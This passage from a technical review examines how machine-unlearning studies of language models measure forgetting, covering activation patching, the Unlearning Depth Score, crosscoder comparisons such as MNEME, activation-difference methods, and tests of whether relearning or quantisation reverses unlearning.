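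Xiang and colleagues also used PCA to compare the unlearned model's hidden states with those of the base model, which was never trained on the invented authors, and the original model, which was trained on all of them. The unlearned model's states were clearly separate from the base model's from the earliest layers onwards. For Chinese questions, they were also separate from the original model's by layer 10. The researchers take this as evidence that unlearning reorganises or suppresses the knowledge without fully removing it.

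The base model is the wrong reference here, because even perfect unlearning should not return the hidden states to those of the base model. A model retrained without the forgotten authors would still have learned about the other 99%. The early separation for Chinese questions is compatible with the cosine similarities, because PCA finds the directions of greatest variation and can separate groups of vectors whose overall cosine similarity is high.

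Xiang and colleagues provide stronger evidence of suppression. They shifted the unlearned model's hidden states along a direction computed from other authors and recovered much of the lost performance.

Hidden states can also change on text unrelated to the forget set. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* reports shifts in the spectrum of activations after unlearning, and its classifiers recognised unlearned models with more than 90% accuracy on unrelated prompts. A shift on forget-set questions may therefore be partly a general side effect of unlearning. Comparing that shift with the shift on unrelated text at each layer would help isolate the part specific to the forgotten subject.

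### Restoring parts of an unlearned model

An intervention can test whether a shift matters for the answer. An early study of this kind, *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hong, Zou and colleagues, 2024), used DPO and gradient difference to make LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B each forget ten well-known subjects, such as Harry Potter and the Olympic Games. The unlearning data for each subject came from the model's own pretraining corpus or an open replication of it, so the knowledge to be forgotten came from pretraining, whereas in TOFU it comes from recent fine-tuning.

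An MLP's output is a weighted sum of value vectors,

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_j m_j(x)\,v_j,$$

where $v_j$ is a column of the down-projection and the coefficient $m_j(x)$ is the activation of hidden unit $j$. Hong and colleagues restored the value vectors, the coefficients or the outputs of the attention blocks, in five adjacent layers at a time. The value vectors are weights. The coefficients and attention outputs are activations, so for these they ran the original model on the same text and copied its values into the unlearned model.

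They measured recovery from the scores (logits) that the model gives to each possible next token. Let $z$ be the original model's scores, $z_u$ the unlearned model's and $z_r$ those after restoration. With the errors averaged over 30 generated tokens for each of ten questions per subject, the recovery score is

$$1-\frac{\mathrm{MSE}(z_r,z)}{\mathrm{MSE}(z_u,z)},$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference. The score is 1 if restoration brings back the original outputs exactly and 0 if it brings them no closer.

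Restoring attention in one layer also changes the inputs to later MLPs, which can partly restore their coefficients. Hong and colleagues therefore ran a stricter version, holding the other two components at their unlearned values.

| Restored component | Recovery, others free to respond | Recovery, others held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | Below 0.001 in every layer | Very small |
| Attention outputs | Above 0.3 to 0.4 in middle and late layers | About 0.08 in LLaMA, 0.2 in OLMo |
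| MLP coefficients | 0.8 or more in the last two or three layers | 0.8 or more in the last three layers |
| Attention outputs and coefficients | Above 0.9 at the peak | Not tested |

The coefficients in the last few layers affect the output most. Hong and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning leaves the knowledge in the value vectors and changes how the model retrieves it. They also found that the methods altered answers to unrelated questions, which fits this conclusion because the same late layers help produce every answer.

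The experiment doesn't show which weight changes are responsible. A late coefficient depends on the up-projection and gate in its own layer, but also on everything that earlier layers have written to the residual stream. Copying it from the original model therefore carries over the effects of nearly all that model's layers. Recovery near the output would be likely even if all the important weight changes were much earlier. With RMU, for example, the late coefficients would differ from the original ones even though no late weights had changed.

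Hong and colleagues restored only the value vectors. Their result suggests that the changes to any five adjacent down-projections were not necessary for the forgetting. It does not show what would happen if the down-projections in all 32 layers were restored together. Restoring the up-projections and gates in the last three layers, and letting the model compute its own coefficients, would show whether the weights there are responsible.

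The finding about value vectors also depends on the method. GROM's edits for WMDP, TOFU and MUSE change only down-projections, so restoring those would bring back the entire original model.

The recovery score covers all the logits, including those of irrelevant tokens, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of the knowledge returned. Adding 2 to every logit, for example, would give a mean squared difference of 4 but leave the model's probabilities unchanged. The experiment also left out changes to the normalisation layers and the output matrix because their cosine similarity with the original weights was above 0.999. A similarity of 0.999 still allows a change of up to about 4.5% at right angles to the original weights.

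### The Unlearning Depth Score

The Unlearning Depth Score tests the hidden states in the opposite direction, by inserting the unlearned model's states into the original model. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) start with a forget-set question and its correct answer, which they split into an opening, such as "The author's full name is", and the fact itself. Every model receives the correct text before each token of the fact, so its probability for that token doesn't depend on what it would have written.

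In the first stage, they run the retrained model and take its residual stream after layer $\ell$, at the positions from which it predicts the fact. They insert these states into the original model at the same layer and let the original model's remaining layers finish the computation. If the fact has $T$ tokens, $y_1$ to $y_T$, the average fall in log-probability is

$$\Delta_\ell^{\text{ret}}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\log p_{\text{orig}}(y_t)-\log p_{\text{ret}\to\text{orig},\,\ell}(y_t)\big].$$

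A large fall means that the original model's states at this layer contained information about the fact that the retrained model's lacked. Lee and colleagues keep the layers where the fall is above 0.05, and call this set $K$. In the second stage, they repeat the procedure with states from the unlearned model, which gives $\Delta_\ell^{\text{unl}}$. The score for the question is

$$\mathrm{UDS}=\frac{\sum_{\ell\in K}\Delta_\ell^{\text{ret}}\;\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\Delta_\ell^{\text{unl}}/\Delta_\ell^{\text{ret}},\,0,\,1\right)}{\sum_{\ell\in K}\Delta_\ell^{\text{ret}}},$$

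where clip replaces negative ratios with 0 and ratios above 1 with 1. A model's score is the average over questions. It is 0 if the original model can still use the unlearned states to produce the facts, and 1 if those states are at least as unhelpful as the retrained model's.

This procedure is better suited than cosine similarity to finding where forgetting takes effect. Only the unlearned weights up to layer $\ell$ affect the state inserted there, and the original weights process it from there. An increase in $\Delta_\ell^{\text{unl}}$ from one layer to the next therefore suggests that the weight changes between them removed or disrupted more of the information.

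Lee and colleagues give the values for one question, whose answer is "historical fiction". The model has 16 layers, numbered 0 to 15, and had been trained with DPO to prefer refusals.

| Layer | Fall with retrained states | Fall with unlearned states | Ratio after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0.00 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.11 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.11 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.23 |
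| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.25 |

The retrained states reach about half of their final effect by layer 11, but the unlearned states reach only a fifth of theirs. So in this example, the forgetting takes effect in later layers than the absence of the knowledge would. The score for the question is 0.21. It gives more weight to late layers because $\Delta_\ell^{\text{ret}}$ is larger there. Of the layers in the table, the last two have 71% of the weight.

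The logit lens, an observational method, gives a very different result for the same question. It applies the original model's output matrix directly to intermediate hidden states to see which tokens they favour. Scored the same way, it gives 0.80 and indicates complete erasure from layer 7 to layer 13. Lee and colleagues explain that unlearning can rotate or distort the hidden states so that the output matrix no longer decodes them properly, while the original model's remaining layers can still use them to produce the answer.

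The last row also shows that this model had forgotten little of the answer when it was given the opening. The average log-probability fell by 0.436, so each token of the answer kept, on average, about 65% of its original probability, compared with 18% for the retrained states. The model had learned to begin with a refusal, and supplying the opening of the answer bypasses that refusal.

This probably also explains their result for a model that had only been fine-tuned to answer "I don't know", which scored an average of 0.62 on yes/no questions but below 0.05 on every other type. The refusal probably competes directly with "yes" because "yes" is the first word of the answer. This is a simpler explanation than Lee and colleagues' suggestion that "I don't know" acts as a negation of a yes/no answer and therefore changes deeper layers.

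### How the methods rank

Lee and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3.2-1B, with 10% of TOFU's authors as the forget set. For each method, they tried a range of settings and chose the one that scored best on forgetting, privacy and utility, without using the depth score.

| Method | Training objective on the forget set | Depth score |
|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | Match the original predictions with the correct token's score lowered | 0.87 |
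| AltPO | Prefer a plausible alternative answer | 0.82 |
| SimNPO | Simplified NPO without the original model as reference | 0.74 |
| IdkDPO | Prefer a refusal to the correct answer | 0.69 |
| RMU | Push hidden states towards a random vector | 0.67 |
| NPO | Lower the answer's probability relative to the original model | 0.62 |
| GD | Lower the answer's probability without a bound | 0.52 |
| IdkNLL | Reproduce a refusal | 0.25 |

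A cutoff score of 0.77 best separated 30 models trained with the forget set from 30 trained without it. By that cutoff, only UNDIAL and AltPO removed the knowledge. UNDIAL ranked first but scored only 0.09 for privacy on the membership inference tests, so its rank is not a sign of good unlearning. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the clipping also gives a ruined hidden state a score of 1, the same as a hidden state that matches the retrained model's.

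Hyperparameters can change the ranking as much as the objective does. Including the depth score in the choice of settings raised the learning rate selected for NPO from $2\times10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$. NPO's depth score rose by 0.20, to about 0.82, which would put it level with AltPO's score in the table. A higher learning rate presumably also moves the weights further, but Lee and colleagues didn't measure the weight differences.

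The score seems to rise with the amount of missing knowledge. In the 1B version, models that had never seen 10% of the forget set scored 0.15, and those that had never seen 50% scored 0.50. When one model trained with the forget set and one trained without it are picked at random from the 60-model test, the one trained without it scores higher 97% of the time. The logit lens ranked such pairs correctly 93% of the time, and a measure based on CKA with the retrained model did so only 65% of the time, where chance is 50%. Similar hidden states, at least as measured by CKA, are therefore weak evidence that two models know the same facts.

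Lee and colleagues also tried inserting only parts of each layer's computation. Inserting the complete residual stream caused the largest fall in every layer, and its lead over the partial insertions grew in later layers. This is what one would expect if information about the answer accumulates over many layers, and it makes it unlikely that a single attention block or MLP contains all of that information.

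### Causal tracing and the best layers to edit

A layer where restoring hidden states brings back an answer is not necessarily a good place to remove that answer by training. Causal tracing, a standard way to look for facts in a model, adds noise to the subject of a question so that the model no longer gives the answer. It then restores the clean hidden states one layer at a time and records where the answer returns. The editing method ROME rewrites a fact with a rank-one change to one down-projection.

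*Behemoth* (2026), a study on synthetic data, found that causal tracing identified the best layers for ROME edits but not for fine-tuning. This is plausibly because ROME, like causal tracing, intervenes at a chosen layer to control what the model retrieves about a subject, whereas fine-tuning can change the answer in any way that lowers the loss. GD and NPO are forms of fine-tuning, so the late layers where Hong and colleagues recovered the original outputs may not be the best layers to train for unlearning.

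## Crosscoders trained on original and unlearned models

PCA distance and CKA each reduce the change in a layer's hidden states to a single number, so they can't show which subjects the change affects. A crosscoder splits the change into thousands of features, many of which a person can recognise, such as text about viruses. This could in principle give a list of what an unlearned model has lost. MNEME seems to be the only study that has tried it on unlearned language models. It reports accuracies of 92% to 98%, but these are hard to interpret.

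### How a crosscoder compares two models

A crosscoder is a variant of the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. The dictionary has many more directions than the hidden state has dimensions, and these directions need not be orthogonal, so unlike singular directions they can match features in superposition.

Training uses paired activations. The experimenter runs the same text through the original and unlearned models and records each token's residual stream after a chosen layer, $h^o$ in the original model and $h^u$ in the unlearned one. An encoder turns the pair into one shared code, a list of numbers $f_1,\dots,f_D$, nearly all of them zero and none negative. Each model has its own decoder, which reconstructs that model's hidden state from the code:

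$$\hat h^o=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^o+b^o,\qquad \hat h^u=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^u+b^u.$$

The vectors $d_j^o$ and $d_j^u$ are the directions of feature $j$ in the two models, and $b^o$ and $b^u$ are constant offsets. The encoder and decoders learn together to minimise

$$\|h^o-\hat h^o\|_2^2+\|h^u-\hat h^u\|_2^2,$$

with a constraint that keeps the number of active features small.

Since both models share the code, differences between them have to appear in the decoders. If the unlearned model no longer uses a feature, its decoder vector $d_j^u$ should shrink towards zero. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compare the lengths of the two vectors with a relative norm, which in this notation is

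$$\Delta_j=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\|d_j^u\|_2-\|d_j^o\|_2}{\max(\|d_j^u\|_2,\|d_j^o\|_2)}\right).$$

A feature whose vector has length 2 in the original model and 0.5 in the unlearned one has a relative norm of 0.125. Minder and colleagues treat a feature as shared if its relative norm is from 0.4 to 0.6, which means the shorter vector is at least 80% as long as the longer one. They treat it as specific to the first model if the value is below 0.1 and to the second if it is above 0.9, which means the shorter vector is less than 20% as long. A feature with a relative norm between 0.1 and 0.4 has weakened in the unlearned model.

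Because the two models share a code, a crosscoder also can't distinguish a feature that the unlearned model has lost from one that it has only stopped activating. Suppose the unlearned model still has a direction for viruses but no longer activates it on text about them. The original model keeps the code active on that text, but the unlearned hidden state doesn't contain the feature, so $d_j^u$ shrinks just as if the direction were gone. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that crosscoders can't distinguish new features from old ones that activate on different text.

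One alternative is to apply the same sparse autoencoder to each model separately, so that a feature can activate differently in each. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) does this for features that indicate whether a model recognises a person or thing, and counts how often they activate on a forgotten name after unlearning with gradient ascent, NPO or RMU.

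### Features wrongly assigned to one model

The way a crosscoder limits the number of active features can also mislabel them. Early crosscoders added an L1 penalty to the loss,

$$\lambda\sum_j f_j\big(\|d_j^o\|_2+\|d_j^u\|_2\big),$$

which makes long decoder vectors costly. Minder and colleagues identify two errors that this can cause.

In complete shrinkage, the penalty pushes a weak feature's decoder vector all the way to zero. If a feature has activation 1 and true length $s$, training sets its decoder length $d$ to minimise $(s-d)^2+\lambda d$, which gives $d=s-\lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda=1$, a feature with true length 2 in the original model and 0.5 in the unlearned model gets decoder lengths of 1.5 and 0. The crosscoder therefore shows the feature as gone from the unlearned model, even though it kept a quarter of its strength.

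In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits a shared feature into two, one for each model. If the feature has length 1 in both models and activation $f$, the penalty is $2f$ for one shared feature and $f+f$ for two separate ones, so the loss is the same either way. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly model-specific features that pointed in exactly the same direction. In an unlearning study, such a pair would look like one feature lost and another gained.

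For a batch of $n$ inputs, BatchTopK keeps the $nk$ activations with the largest $f_j(\|d_j^o\|_2+\|d_j^u\|_2)$ and sets the rest to zero, so each input uses $k$ features on average. This avoids penalising length. Splitting a shared feature in two uses two of the $nk$ activations instead of one each time the feature is active.

Latent scaling tests whether a feature is really specific to one model. Minder and colleagues developed it for features that seem to appear during fine-tuning, but the same calculation works for features that seem to disappear. It finds the multiple of the original model's direction that best fits the unlearned hidden states:

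$$\beta_j^u=\arg\min_{\beta}\sum_x\|\beta f_j(x)\,d_j^o-h^u(x)\|_2^2.$$

Doing the same with $h^o$ gives $\beta_j^o$. A ratio $\beta_j^u/\beta_j^o$ near 0 suggests that the feature really is missing from the unlearned model, and a ratio near 1 suggests that it is as strong as before. To identify which type of error the crosscoder made, one can repeat the calculation with its reconstructions or its reconstruction errors in place of the hidden states. A decoupled feature shows up in the reconstruction, and a shrunken feature shows up in the error.

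Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B at layer 13. The L1 crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as specific to the chat model, but most of them failed the latent scaling tests. Most of the features that the BatchTopK crosscoder labelled as chat-specific passed these tests.

To test whether these features affect behaviour, they added selected features to the base model's hidden states and let the chat model's remaining layers finish the computation. Near the start of a response, adding all the features closed 78% of the gap to the chat model's predictions. Of the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative norms, the top half closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half 6%. So the relative norm identifies features that matter for the chat model's behaviour, at least with BatchTopK.

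Over whole responses, all the features together closed only 59% of the gap. The part of the chat model's hidden states that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it did reconstruct. Minder and colleagues mainly studied features specific to the chat model. They left largely unexplored the features specific to the base model, which correspond to what unlearning should remove.

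### MNEME's predictions for RMU

Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, used crosscoders to predict which subjects a model would get worse at as a side effect of unlearning. They applied RMU to instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3-8B and to Zephyr-7B. Accuracy on WMDP fell to about 30%, while the score for general ability stayed at about 52%. They then trained a BatchTopK crosscoder for each model on the hidden states at layer 14, using about 200 million tokens from the Pile, a large, varied text collection.

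The crosscoders used a $k$ of 100 and an expansion factor of 32, so the dictionary had 32 times as many features as the hidden state has dimensions. For Llama-3.2-3B, that is 98,304 features.

To predict where the unlearned model got worse, MNEME first uses decoder norms to find the features that changed. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model reads the passages that activate each feature most strongly and briefly describes what they have in common. A language model shortens the description to a one- or two-word label, such as "religion", and Kassem and colleagues compare the labels with the MMLU subjects on which the unlearned model got worse. They didn't look at the list of subjects until the labels were final, which prevents the most obvious kind of leakage.

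MNEME's reported accuracy is 96% for Llama-3.2-3B, 98% for Zephyr-7B and 92% for Llama-3-8B. A random baseline, which flips a coin for each subject, scores 47% for all three. A second baseline, in which GPT-4o guesses the affected subjects from the topic of the unlearning data, also scores far below MNEME. The abstract gives an accuracy of "up to 95%", which is lower than two of the three results. The introduction and results also give different accuracies for a separate experiment on harmful behaviour, 50% and 68%.

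The comparison with chance is hard to interpret because Kassem and colleagues don't say how many subjects were affected. A coin flip is right about half the time regardless of that number, but if 8 of MMLU's 57 subjects had got worse, always predicting "unaffected" would be 86% accurate. They also don't say how large a drop counts as an effect or how many changed features it takes to flag a subject.

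Scores from another of their experiments suggest a further problem. They fine-tuned a coding model to write insecure code and predicted which subjects in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, would suffer:

| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50.0% | 100% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o's guesses | 46.2% | 100% | 46.2% |
| MNEME | 92.2% | 91.5% | 63.0% |

The baselines and MNEME seem to have been evaluated on different tests. Precision is the share of flagged subjects that were affected, and recall is the share of affected subjects that were flagged. Random guesses can be expected to have 100% precision only if every subject in the test was affected. Accuracy then equals recall, as it does in both baseline rows. Accuracy and recall differ in MNEME's row, so its test must have included unaffected subjects.

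MNEME's figures imply that about 18% of its subjects were affected, so always predicting "unaffected" would have scored about 82%. MNEME's 92% is about 10 points better than that, instead of more than 40. The same calculation isn't possible for the RMU models because Kassem and colleagues give no precision or recall for them.

### What MNEME can tell us about forgetting

Predicting which subjects got worse, even perfectly, would not show that RMU removed knowledge. If RMU disrupts the hidden states on biology text, biology features will probably weaken and biology scores will probably fall, whether or not the facts are still in the weights. Kassem and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. A better test of the features' causal role would be to restore the weakened features in the unlearned model and check whether it answers WMDP questions correctly again.

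A method that needs less compute might predict the side effects just as well. For each subject, one could collect passages from the Pile and measure how far the average hidden state moves at layer 14. MNEME's crosscoder would be worth the extra compute if it predicted the drops better than this measurement, or found affected subjects that nobody had thought to check.

Kassem and colleagues also write that the distribution of decoder norms shifts left as forgetting increases from 10% to 50%, and suggest that features are progressively suppressed or removed. They give no plot or numbers. If they mean absolute norms, the shift could be misleading, because halving a feature's decoder vectors and doubling its activation gives the same reconstruction. If they mean relative norms, a shift in the whole distribution would suggest broad damage rather than the removal of a few hazardous features, since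 most features of the Pile are unrelated to weapons.

Latent scaling could have provided a check, but the study used only decoder norms for the RMU models. The version of latent scaling it describes is also flawed, because it fits a multiple of each model's own decoder vector to that model's hidden states, whereas Minder and colleagues use the same vector for both models. Training has already fitted the length of each decoder vector to its own model, so the best multiple should be close to 1 in both, even if the feature is ten times weaker after unlearning.

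Kassem and colleagues write in the abstract that further training on the text that most activates the changed features partly reverses the side effects, but the paper contains no such experiment.

### Simpler comparisons of activations

A crosscoder can also explain nearly all the variance in the hidden states and still miss the effects of unlearning. MNEME's crosscoders explained over 95% of it. If the original and unlearned hidden states differ by a vector whose squared length is only 1% of theirs, a crosscoder could give both models identical decoders and still explain that much.

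Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, found that standard crosscoders consistently fail in this way after narrow fine-tuning, which means fine-tuning on a single topic or behaviour. The features that fine-tuning changes are rare and weak, so the crosscoder uses its limited number of active features on what the models have in common. Their version adds a loss for the difference between the two hidden states,

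$$\Big\|(h^u-h^o)-\sum_{j\in S}f_j\,(d_j^u-d_j^o)\Big\|_2^2,$$

where $S$ leaves out the 20% of features reserved for what the models share. Across ten fine-tuned models, adding or subtracting the features it found changed the fine-tuned behaviour. None of the ten had undergone unlearning, but the problem should be similar for a small forget set, such as two of TOFU's authors.

Delta-Crosscoder only matched a much simpler method, the Activation Difference Lens. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) run 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through the original and fine-tuned models. At the middle layer, they average the difference in hidden states for each of the first five tokens. This gives five vectors and uses about 50,000 token positions, whereas each MNEME crosscoder used about 200 million tokens.

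Two methods were used to interpret the vectors. Patchscope inserts a vector into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a word, and records which words become likely. Steering adds the vector to the model's hidden states as it generates text. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking cakes, both methods produced words and text about cooking, although the web text was unrelated to baking.

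The researchers gave these results to a GPT-5 agent and asked it to identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. The agent could also send five prompts to each pair of models. It identified the broad purpose for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models. An agent without the activation differences did so for 39%, even though it could send 50 prompts. The fine-tuned models had learned false facts, harmful advice, a hidden preference or a secret word, and none was an unlearned model.

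The same vectors might not work as well on unlearned models. In terms of the crosscoder's features, the average difference is approximately

$$\overline{h^u-h^o}\approx\sum_j \overline{f_j}\,(d_j^u-d_j^o)+(b^u-b^o),$$

where the bars are averages over the text. A feature that is active on one token in 10,000 contributes only a ten-thousandth of its change. The average therefore picks up changes that occur everywhere, which are common after narrow fine-tuning. Minder, Slocum and colleagues think this is because all the training examples share a topic, so the model can lower its loss by always leaning towards that topic.

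Mixing in as many unrelated documents as fine-tuning documents weakened the effect, and the agent could no longer reliably identify even the broad purpose of the fine-tuning. The retain term already does something similar in most unlearning runs, and RMU's version directly limits how far the hidden states move. Some trace must remain, since the classifiers in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* worked on unrelated prompts, but it may not reveal the forgotten topic.

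### Effects on inputs and changes in weights

The weight difference $\Delta W$ includes every change to a matrix, even one that acts on an input direction that never occurs in real text. A crosscoder misses such a change because the change never affects the hidden states. It also detects the effects of changes in earlier layers, so MNEME could find changed features at layer 14 although RMU usually trains only layers 5 to 7. For the same reason, a crosscoder can't identify the matrix responsible.

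A crosscoder misses changes that its training text doesn't trigger. The Pile should contain nothing about TOFU's invented authors, so a crosscoder trained on it would be unlikely to learn a feature for any of them. A real topic that appears in one passage per 100 million tokens would come up only about twice in MNEME's sample. Rare topics are less of a problem for WeightWatch because its directions come from $\Delta W$.

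Adding examples of the unlearned topic to the crosscoder's training text would help, but only if the auditor already suspects what the topic is. Otherwise, the auditor could use $\Delta W$ to search a large corpus for text on which the edit has an unusually strong effect, and add that text to the training sample.

Other sparse methods could link features more closely to the weights. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses sparse features to represent what reasoning training changed, and traces how they interact through the original model's MLPs. In one case, it connects these features to the model's tendency to write "Wait" and reconsider. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares models from different families, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Neither paper examines unlearning.

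### Selected features against random directions

A feature that is more active on hazardous text isn't necessarily a good place to intervene. *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (Seo and Kim, 2026) tested this on LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a model that writes by gradually filling in masked words instead of adding one word at a time. At each of three layers, Seo and Kim chose the 64 sparse-autoencoder features that were most active on cybersecurity text relative to ordinary text. They trained a LoRA update to suppress those features' directions in the hidden states, and repeated the training with random directions.

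| Directions suppressed | WMDP cybersecurity accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 43.0% | 64.6% |
| 64 random directions | 32.4% | 62.2% |
| Directions of 64 random features | 30.2% | 61.7% |
| Directions of the 64 selected features | 26.8% | 60.3% |

Random directions lowered cybersecurity accuracy about two thirds as much as selected features did, and they lowered MMLU scores less. The low cybersecurity scores aren't good evidence of forgetting, because the models gave empty answers to 91% of cybersecurity prompts with selected features and 90% with random directions. At a much weaker setting, averaged over three training seeds, random directions lowered cybersecurity accuracy as much as selected features did.

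The same control would be useful for MNEME. If restoring its weakened biology features brought back WMDP accuracy, restoring an equal number of random features should not.

*Suppression or Deletion* (2026) describes a restoration test that uses a sparse autoencoder to find class-specific features and steering to restore them. A successful restoration could overstate how much knowledge remains, because adding a "virus" direction to the hidden state gives the later layers information that the unlearned model may no longer be able to compute from the text. The result would show that the later layers can still use the feature, but not that the earlier layers still produce it.

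### Adding a retrained model

MNEME compares the unlearned model only with the original. No published crosscoder study of a language model seems to include a retrained model, so it isn't known which of the changed features should have changed.

Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (*Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, 2026) make this comparison for image classifiers, using principal components of the hidden states as features. They distinguish features that the retrained model has and the unlearned one lacks from features that only the unlearned model has. They removed 20% of the training images, applied eight unlearning methods and measured how much of the retrained model's feature set each model lacked on unrelated pictures of flowers. This discrepancy was 0.049 for the original model and ranged from 0.050 to 0.160 for the unlearned models, so on these pictures no unlearned model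 was closer to the retrained model than the original was.

They also prove that matching a retrained model can require new features. In their example, a shortcut predicts the label throughout the data. A second pattern predicts the correct label in the retain set but the wrong one in the forget set. These effects cancel, so the original model learns only the shortcut. After retraining without the forget set, which can be arbitrarily small, the model relies mainly on the second pattern. Researchers who train a crosscoder on the original and unlearned models could mistake such a feature for a side effect of unlearning, although retraining would have produced it too.

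A crosscoder with a third decoder, for a retrained model, could address this. If the crosscoder's training text included TOFU's questions about authors, a feature that weakened in both the unlearned and retrained models would be consistent with correct forgetting. A feature that weakened only in the unlearned model would be a sign of damage, and one that weakened only in the retrained model would be a sign of incomplete forgetting. Measuring how much features vary without any unlearning would require several models retrained with different random seeds.

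Such a crosscoder should also be tested on models in which the knowledge is known to remain. *Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) created such models by teaching GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B the birthplaces of invented people, then unlearning some of them with the lower layers frozen. Below the lowest trained layer, the hidden states are identical to the original model's, so a crosscoder there should find only shared features. A crosscoder above that layer could wrongly show the same facts as gone. This mistake would be easy to miss with MNEME because it uses a single layer.

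Examining every layer might still not be enough. Kaleem trained linear probes to predict the birthplace from a weighted sum of a hidden state's values. In the Qwen models unlearned with NPO and RMU, the probes did about as badly as in a model that had never learned the facts. Yet both unlearned models then learned the facts faster than that model did. A crosscoder could miss whatever made them faster, because its features are also directions in the hidden state.

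## Whether the shape of the update predicts how easily forgetting is reversed

Kaleem's unlearned models evidently kept something that the probes missed. Researchers can look for such leftovers by changing the unlearned weights a little further and checking whether the answers return. Relearning tests do this by training the model briefly, and quantisation tests by rounding the weights to a few bits, as many people do anyway to run a model on smaller hardware. If the size, rank or direction of $\Delta W$ predicted the results, researchers could judge how lasting the forgetting was without running the tests.

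A relearning test needs a control, because training on the forgotten facts would teach them to any model. The experimenter can train on one part of the forget set and test on another part that shares little information with it, or give a retrained model the same training. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an evaluation by Deeb and Roger, which split the forget set this way, recovered more than 88% of the forgotten knowledge.

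### Distance from the original weights

The main evidence about the size of the update comes from image classifiers. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-18, a network with 11 million weights, on the 50,000 small photographs of CIFAR-10, then made it unlearn 500 of them. They chose atypical pictures, such as unusual aeroplanes, because a network retrained without typical pictures still classifies them correctly. The network retrained without the atypical aeroplanes classified about half of them correctly.

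Several unlearning methods also reduced accuracy on the forgotten pictures to about 50%. But ten more passes over the retain set, which contains none of those pictures, raised it to nearly 100%, while the retrained network stayed near 50%. Siddiqui and colleagues then plotted the L2 distance between the original and unlearned weights for twelve methods, and found that forgetting was easiest to reverse for the methods that had changed the weights least.

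They also tested the effect of distance by deliberately increasing it with two methods. Weight Distortion adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retain set. In a network with about 11 million weights, the noise alone moves the weights by about $0.02\sqrt{11{,}000{,}000}\approx 66$. Weight Dist Reg adds a term to the loss that rewards distance from the original weights. These two methods moved the weights furthest and were among the most resistant to relearning.

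The table compares Weight Distortion to fine-tuning on the retain set with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step. It shows the accuracy, in percent, on the forgotten pictures before and after further training on the retain set alone.

| Unlearning epochs | Weight decay, before | Weight decay, after | Weight Distortion, before | Weight Distortion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
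| 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 43.5 | 61.1 |
| 10 | 94.5 | 99.3 | 52.8 | 61.4 |
| 50 | 60.0 | 82.2 | 50.5 | 59.6 |
| 100 | 41.8 | 66.1 | 45.8 | 58.6 |

The last row is the fairest comparison, because both networks had forgotten about equally well. Relearning then raised accuracy by 24 points with weight decay and by 13 with Weight Distortion, which had moved the weights further. However, the Weight Distortion network was less accurate on ordinary test pictures after relearning, classifying 89.6% correctly, against 92.8% with weight decay. Siddiqui and colleagues found that, across methods, those most resistant to relearning had the lowest test accuracy.

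Distance alone can't make forgetting hard to reverse. Reordering a network's hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, can move the weights a long way, but the network would still produce the same outputs and relearn exactly as before. Weight Distortion probably works because the noise damages everything the network has stored, and the retain set repairs only what it covers. Distance would then indicate how much was overwritten. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) takes this idea further by repeatedly mixing random weights into the model. Enough repetitions would return the model to a random starting point, far from the original but useless.

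The link with distance also has exceptions. With ResNet-34, which has about twice as many weights as ResNet-18, forgetting by Weight Dist Reg became easy to reverse. Siddiqui and colleagues attribute this to reusing the settings from ResNet-18. They plot distances only for ResNet-18, so it isn't clear whether Weight Dist Reg failed to move the larger network far enough or moved it far without making the forgetting harder to reverse.

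The evidence for language models is mixed. REPO's developers link large weight changes to resistance to relearning, and Xu and colleagues found that the largest shifts in hidden states accompanied irreversible forgetting, but neither result isolates the effect of distance. In early experiments, however, Sondej and colleagues found that longer unlearning runs caused more forgetting at first but less resistance to relearning. Longer runs usually move the weights further, so they should have produced more resistance if distance made forgetting harder to reverse.

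### Why rounding might undo a small change

Quantisation seems to give size a more direct role. A simple version replaces each weight $w$ in a group with the nearest multiple of a step $s$:

$$Q(w)=s\cdot\mathrm{round}(w/s),\qquad s=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}},$$

where $N$ is the number of bits. If the largest weight in the group is 0.1064, the 4-bit step is $0.1064/8=0.0133$.

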